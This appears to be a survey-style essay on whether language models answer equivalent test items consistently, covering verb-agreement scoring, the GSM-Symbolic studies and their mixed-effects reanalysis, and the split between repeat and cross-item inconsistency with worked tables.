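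## Whether differences within pairs exceed chance and hidden difficulty

Lake and Baroni designed SCAN so that "walk" and "run" are interchangeable, and a trained SCAN network normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same command. English verbs, however, differ in frequency and meaning, and a chatbot usually generates its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. When a language model gets only one half of a pair right, the other half may be harder, or the difference may be due to chance.

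### Agreement with arbitrary verbs

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, asked whether models can match a verb to its subject for any verb at all. In the usual test, a model reads a context such as "The keys to the cabinet ..." and passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers write the contexts as templates and choose a few verbs by hand, for example "like", "hate" and "love". Newman and colleagues replaced this test with two scores, both computed over a long list of verbs:

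equally weighted score = share of verbs for which P(correct form) > P(wrong form)

model-weighted score = total P(correct forms) / total P(correct and wrong forms)

The equally weighted score measures systematicity, because every verb counts the same. The model-weighted score measures how often the model would produce a correct form if it generated the verb itself. In their toy example, which has only the verbs "be" and "exist", the model correctly gives a higher probability to "are" than to "is", but incorrectly gives a higher probability to "exists" than to "exist". The two correct forms together have a probability of 70%. The model would score 100% on a test with "be" alone, but its equally weighted score is 50% and its model-weighted score is 70%.

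They collected 3,562 verbs and could use between 980 and 1,265 of them for each model, because both forms had to be in the model's vocabulary. The table shows percentage scores for two of their four models.

| Context | BERT: usual verbs | BERT: equally weighted | BERT: model-weighted | GPT-2: usual verbs | GPT-2: equally weighted | GPT-2: model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
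| Clause after a verb like "said" | 89 | 67 | 92 | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a phrase like "to the cabinet" | 93 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| BLiMP sentences | 90 | 73 | 81 | 91 | 75 | 82 |

Across all four models and ten kinds of context, the equally weighted score was never higher than the score with the usual verbs. The hand-picked verbs therefore make models look more systematic than they are. If a model treated all verbs alike, the two scores would agree. BERT's 22-point gap in the second row means that its success in a given context often depends on the verb.

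However, these errors are partly predictable from the model's probabilities, though not from English grammar alone. Models did better on verbs to which they assigned higher probability in the context. With object relative clauses, BERT got over 94% right among the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability, but under 80% among those in the bottom 0.001%.

A few hand-picked verbs can also make a model look less accurate than it usually is. In "The senators that the skater ... are young", BERT rated "like" as more probable than the correct "likes". The verbs it rated most probable there were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it gave the correct form of each a higher probability than the incorrect one.

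A test of systematicity can fairly expect correct agreement even for a verb that hardly fits the sentence, since the agreement rule doesn't depend on whether the sentence makes sense. But some of GPT-2's apparent errors may be correct. It reads only the words before the verb, and "The officer experience" could begin "The officer experience is overwhelming", where "experience" is a noun. SCAN has no such ambiguities.

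### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied a similar idea to mathematics. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with gaps for names and numbers. They used each template to make 50 new versions of its problem, then arranged these into 50 sets, each with one version of every problem. They tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models usually wrote the most probable next word at every step, so sampling added no randomness.

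Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Accuracy also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

The variation between sets is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Gemma2-9B got 79.1% of the new versions right on average. If it had solved each question independently with that probability, accuracy on sets of 100 would have had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically have been about 18 points apart. The actual standard deviation was smaller, at 3.0 points.

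A model that applied one correct procedure to every version of a problem would have shown no variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues were right that the variation needs an explanation, but it could have several. Changing a name from Sophie to Liam should make little or no difference to a problem's difficulty, but changing the numbers can make it harder, because some sums are harder than others even for a person who knows the procedure.

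Another experiment added a clause that looked relevant but was not needed for the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* re-tested this on newer models and found a much smaller effect after removing questions whose two versions may not have been equivalent, because the added clause might change the calculation.

### A re-evaluation with mixed-effects models

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* had already used the GSM-Symbolic paper as a case study in how to improve the statistics of such tests. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the open models, none larger than 27 billion parameters.

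Their main objection is that 50 versions of one problem are not independent, because a model that can't handle the story behind the problem will probably fail most of them. Since 1973, psychologists who study language have called a related mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher commits it by testing a few words or sentences and drawing conclusions about the whole language, without allowing for the chance that other words would have given a different result. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with the handful of verbs usually used in agreement tests, or with two examples from SCAN.

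A mixed-effects model allows for this. For each language model, Długosz and colleagues fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + v × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Each template has its own baseline, so problems can differ in difficulty. The baselines are called random effects because the method treats the 100 templates as a sample from a larger population with a bell-shaped spread of difficulty. The number v is a fixed effect, the same for all templates, and measures how much harder the new versions are after accounting for each problem's difficulty.

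For the small model phi-2, the new versions multiplied the odds of a correct solution by 0.23. If the model solved an original problem with a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1), it would solve a new version with a probability of 48% (odds of 0.92 to 1).

To see how much v could depend on the choice of problems, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the equation, and repeated this 2,000 times. They drew whole templates to keep all versions of a problem together. If v changes sign in many of the repetitions, the data don't show a reliable difference.

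With this method, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only phi-2's drop in accuracy, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant.

This result undermines the claim that every model was affected, but it doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, even the 7.1-point drop for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was not significant (p = 0.078). Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This pattern is too consistent to be separate luck in each model, but the models all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than a typical version, every model would show a drop.

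The new versions may have been harder because they contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers were larger than in the originals (p < 0.001), although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues then added number size, measured as the sum of the numbers' base-10 logarithms, to the equation. Larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight affected models. After accounting for number size, the difference between originals and new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight.

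They also changed the worked examples that the models saw before each question, and the models reacted in different ways:

| Model | What happened | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | The drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of calculating | Weak arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | The drop remained after a simple rewording but disappeared when the examples listed all given quantities first | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
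| gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B | The drop occurred only with the original examples, and large numbers did not explain it | Patterns learned from training data |
| Llama 3 8B | It often gave no answer when the examples had a new format | Trouble with following a format and calculating at once |

Długosz and colleagues present these causes as hypotheses, since they did not look inside the models. The arithmetic explanation is plausible for phi-2 but incomplete, because the model's drop remained significant with the original examples even after the researchers accounted for larger numbers. The models reacted differently, so a single explanation for all of them is unlikely.

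### How many pairs split

The mixed-effects model tests whether new versions are harder on average. Like McNemar's test, it can miss a neural model that gets only one version right in many pairs, if the failures are split about evenly between original and new versions. The paper's smaller tables contain enough data to estimate how often this happened.

Each of the 50 sets contains one version of every problem. If versions ended up in sets at random, the variation between sets depends only on how inconsistent the model is within problems, and

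share of split pairs ≈ 200 × (standard deviation between sets)²

where a split pair is two new versions of one problem with different results, and the standard deviation is a fraction (0.03 for 3 points). The last column of this table shows the share that would split if the problem made no difference and each version were a separate toss of the same weighted coin.

| Model | Accuracy on new versions | Same result on all 51 versions | Estimated split pairs | Split pairs if the problem made no difference |
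|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-27b-it | 87.6% | 56% of problems | 7% | 22% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 82.6% | 42% | 18% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.9% | 30% | 22% | 42% |
| gemma-7b | 47.7% | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| phi-2 | 39.7% | 16% | 23% | 48% |

In all five models, pairs split less often than they would by chance, in most cases about half as often or less. Much of what looks like erratic failure is therefore hidden difficulty, because some problems are hard for the model in nearly every version and others are easy. A test that ignored the templates would not detect this.

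But the remaining splits are common. Gemma-7b did almost equally well on the originals (48.0%) and the new versions (47.7%), a difference with a p-value of 0.95. Yet for 90 of the 100 problems it got at least one version right and at least one wrong. Even a model that solved each version with a probability of 98% would get at least one of 51 versions wrong for most problems, so the estimate that 24% of pairs are split is more informative. A model that always applied the same correct procedure would be expected to split none.

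Some of these splits are systematic. If a model fails the versions with large numbers, for example, many of the splits can be predicted from number size. The 24% is therefore an upper limit on the share of pairs that split for no discernible reason. Finding a tighter limit would require adding further predictors to the equation, such as the operations involved or how strongly the model's internal vectors interfere, and measuring how many splits remain unexplained.

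### Two kinds of inconsistency

When a model samples its answers, a pair can also split by luck. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this kind of variation. They asked a fixed model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. If answers count as right or wrong and p is the share of right ones, the division is

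error = 1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, where bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. The second is the variance, the scatter around that average. They call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. They used this form for programming tasks, where each answer must pass a number of tests, and a related formula based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

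The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was true even among answers to the same question, where longer and shorter reasoning led to similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged.

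This measures repeat inconsistency, where a model gets different results when it answers the same question several times. The minimal pairs from SCAN show cross-item inconsistency, where a model gets different results on questions that the rules treat alike. A model can have either one without the other. Suppose three models each answer four equivalent versions of a question, ten times per version. The table shows the number of correct answers.

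| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Accuracy | Error-incoherence | Variation due to the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Model C | 9 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

Model A is consistent on every version, but nothing in the rules explains why it fails versions 2 and 4. Model B is unreliable, but equally so on every version. A researcher who tested each version only once could not tell the two models apart, because B would also get some versions right and others wrong. Averaging many answers would reduce B's errors but not A's.

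The SCAN network is like model A, so its errors would have an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with systematic misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance with accidents. But errors can be perfectly repeatable without following any rule or goal a person could identify. A low error-incoherence shows that a model will repeat its mistake on the same input, but not what it will do on a similar one.

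Two details of their method make the distinction even less clear. On the multiple-choice questions, each repetition also used a different random selection of worked examples, so part of the measured variance comes from changes in the input. In older statistical work, variance usually means differences between models trained with different seeds. Measuring that kind of variance would suit the SCAN experiment well, since it would show whether the same pairs fail in every network.

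The re-tests of MLC require the same care. The low accuracies that Woydt and colleagues found on the worst episodes combine both kinds of inconsistency, whereas Goodale and Mascarenhas tested for cross-item inconsistency by changing the words and colours.

Separating the two requires several versions of each question and several answers to each version. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the basic equation, in which the total variance of a score is the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds a level for different wordings of the prompt. For minimal pairs, the levels would be the frame, the word that fills it, and the repetition. The last column of the table above shows the share of variance that comes from the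 word.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes most of the variance in scores to differences between tasks and between questions, and only about 1% to repetition. That 1% reflects whole runs that turn out better or worse than others, so it does not show that a model answers individual questions consistently. If a model solves question 5 in one run and question 6 in the next, its overall score stays the same, and the inconsistency would fall in the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

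### Newer models

The models in the GSM-Symbolic paper are now old and weak. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to 14 stronger models and averaged at least five answers per question, which removes most of the chance variation. Accuracy on the new versions was lower than on the originals by 0.8 points for Grok 3, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 for GPT-5 with medium reasoning and 2.2 for o3. These drops are much smaller than the average of 5.3 points in the small open models.

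They also rewrote the stories while keeping the numbers and the answer, for example by turning a plague that infects people into a rumour that spreads. This is closer to a minimal pair than the original test, since the arithmetic stays the same. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points when they rewrote the original problems and 7.6 when they rewrote the new versions. But to remove easy problems, they discarded many rewritten ones on which three other models agreed. This probably makes the remaining questions harder, so not all of the drop can count as inconsistency.

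Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, created 4,473 tests from the same 100 problems using seven kinds of change, most of which do not affect the answer. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model phi4-mini. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. In every row except the first, tests with larger changes count more.

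| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 89 | 72 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 92 | 87 | 69 |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 99 | 94 | 85 | 47 |
| Additional text that isn't needed | 99 | 93 | 65 | 78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87 | 74 | 69 | 56 |

The two stronger models hardly reacted to surface changes. The weaker two each had a different weakness. Additional text hurt GPT-4o mini but not phi4-mini, while spelling errors hurt phi4-mini but not GPT-4o mini. These failures are systematic in the ordinary sense, since the kind of change predicts them. Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. All four models usually flagged missing essential information, but the three commercial models made another very predictable mistake when a problem rested on an impossible premise, flagging it only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually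 calculating an answer.

Golsefid reports averages but not how often the result changed for individual problems. o4-mini is so accurate that few results could have changed, but for the weaker models, a small difference in accuracy could hide many changes in both directions.

Some tests of models from 2025 and 2026 count changes on individual questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the languages, but each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, which a test of averages misses.

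GPT-5 answered 79.9% correctly. If its results in the two languages had been independent, 32% of the questions would have split, so here too question difficulty explains much of the pattern. The rest could be a real effect of language on particular questions or luck, and the experiment can't separate these because each model answered each question only once per language.

Chance matters less in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), where 13 models answered paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics with deterministic decoding, which is meant to produce the same answer every time. In the worst case, the answers to 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the question was paraphrased. Changes in both directions suggest that the paraphrases were not simply harder. These changes are cross-item inconsistency like that of model A.

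*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of logic questions correctly in their basic form but was consistent across all reformulations in only 86.6% of the 350 families of equivalent questions. If every version had failed independently at the basic error rate of 1.1%, each family would need about 13 versions for that many to be inconsistent. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same basic accuracy but was consistent in only 60.3% of families, or 85.4% with reasoning switched on.

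In the smaller model, the type of reformulation predicted many of the failures. GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7% of changes to the passive voice but only 72.4% of contrapositives, in which "if A then B" becomes "if not B then not A". A contrapositive requires an extra step of logic, so it and the original sentence are not a minimal pair in the sense that "walk" and "run" are. The result looks more like a weak rule than unsystematic error.

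*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports larger effects from plain typing errors. With random keyboard slips in the questions, GPT-5.4 fell from 88% to 77% on one set of 100 questions and from 95% to 79% on another. Its reasoning mode lost 14.7 points on average. By contrast, o4-mini did well in Golsefid's test, but the questions and the kinds of noise were different. A typing error can also destroy information needed for the answer, so that the two versions of a question are no longer equivalent.

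Other studies measured how often models answer the same question inconsistently. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 users' questions to each model ten times. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. The criterion was lenient because it only required the answers to support each other more often than not. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 wrote in one answer that HTTPS guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees only one.

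*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes one of the few experiments that measure variation across both repetitions and wordings. The two models answered 15 questions about bird flu in five wordings, 30 times each. Their answers kept the same central meaning across both. But the scores measure similarity of meaning, so a model that made the same factual mistake every time would also score well.

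Two studies from October 2026 tested the most recent models on solvable engineering problems paired with flawed versions. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra each solved all 25 solvable problems at least once in three attempts. The models were less reliable at recognizing the flawed versions. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three earlier runs but only 12 of 30 in a new one, and its apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 disappeared.

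If results varied independently from problem to problem, a model that usually rejects about 26 of 30 would almost never drop to 12. Something must have affected the whole run, such as a change in the model or its settings, but we can't tell what from the results. Repeating the questions within a single run would not have uncovered this.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) contains a small example of the opposite problem, a stable total that hides changes in individual results. In one exploratory comparison, Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems under one condition and 10 under another. Seven of the 18 results changed, four from accepted to rejected and three from rejected to accepted. Because each problem had only one answer per condition, those changes could be cross-item or repeat inconsistency.

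None of these tests both changes only an interchangeable word, such as a name, and scores many answers to each version. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models still make errors like those in SCAN, or how rare such errors have become.
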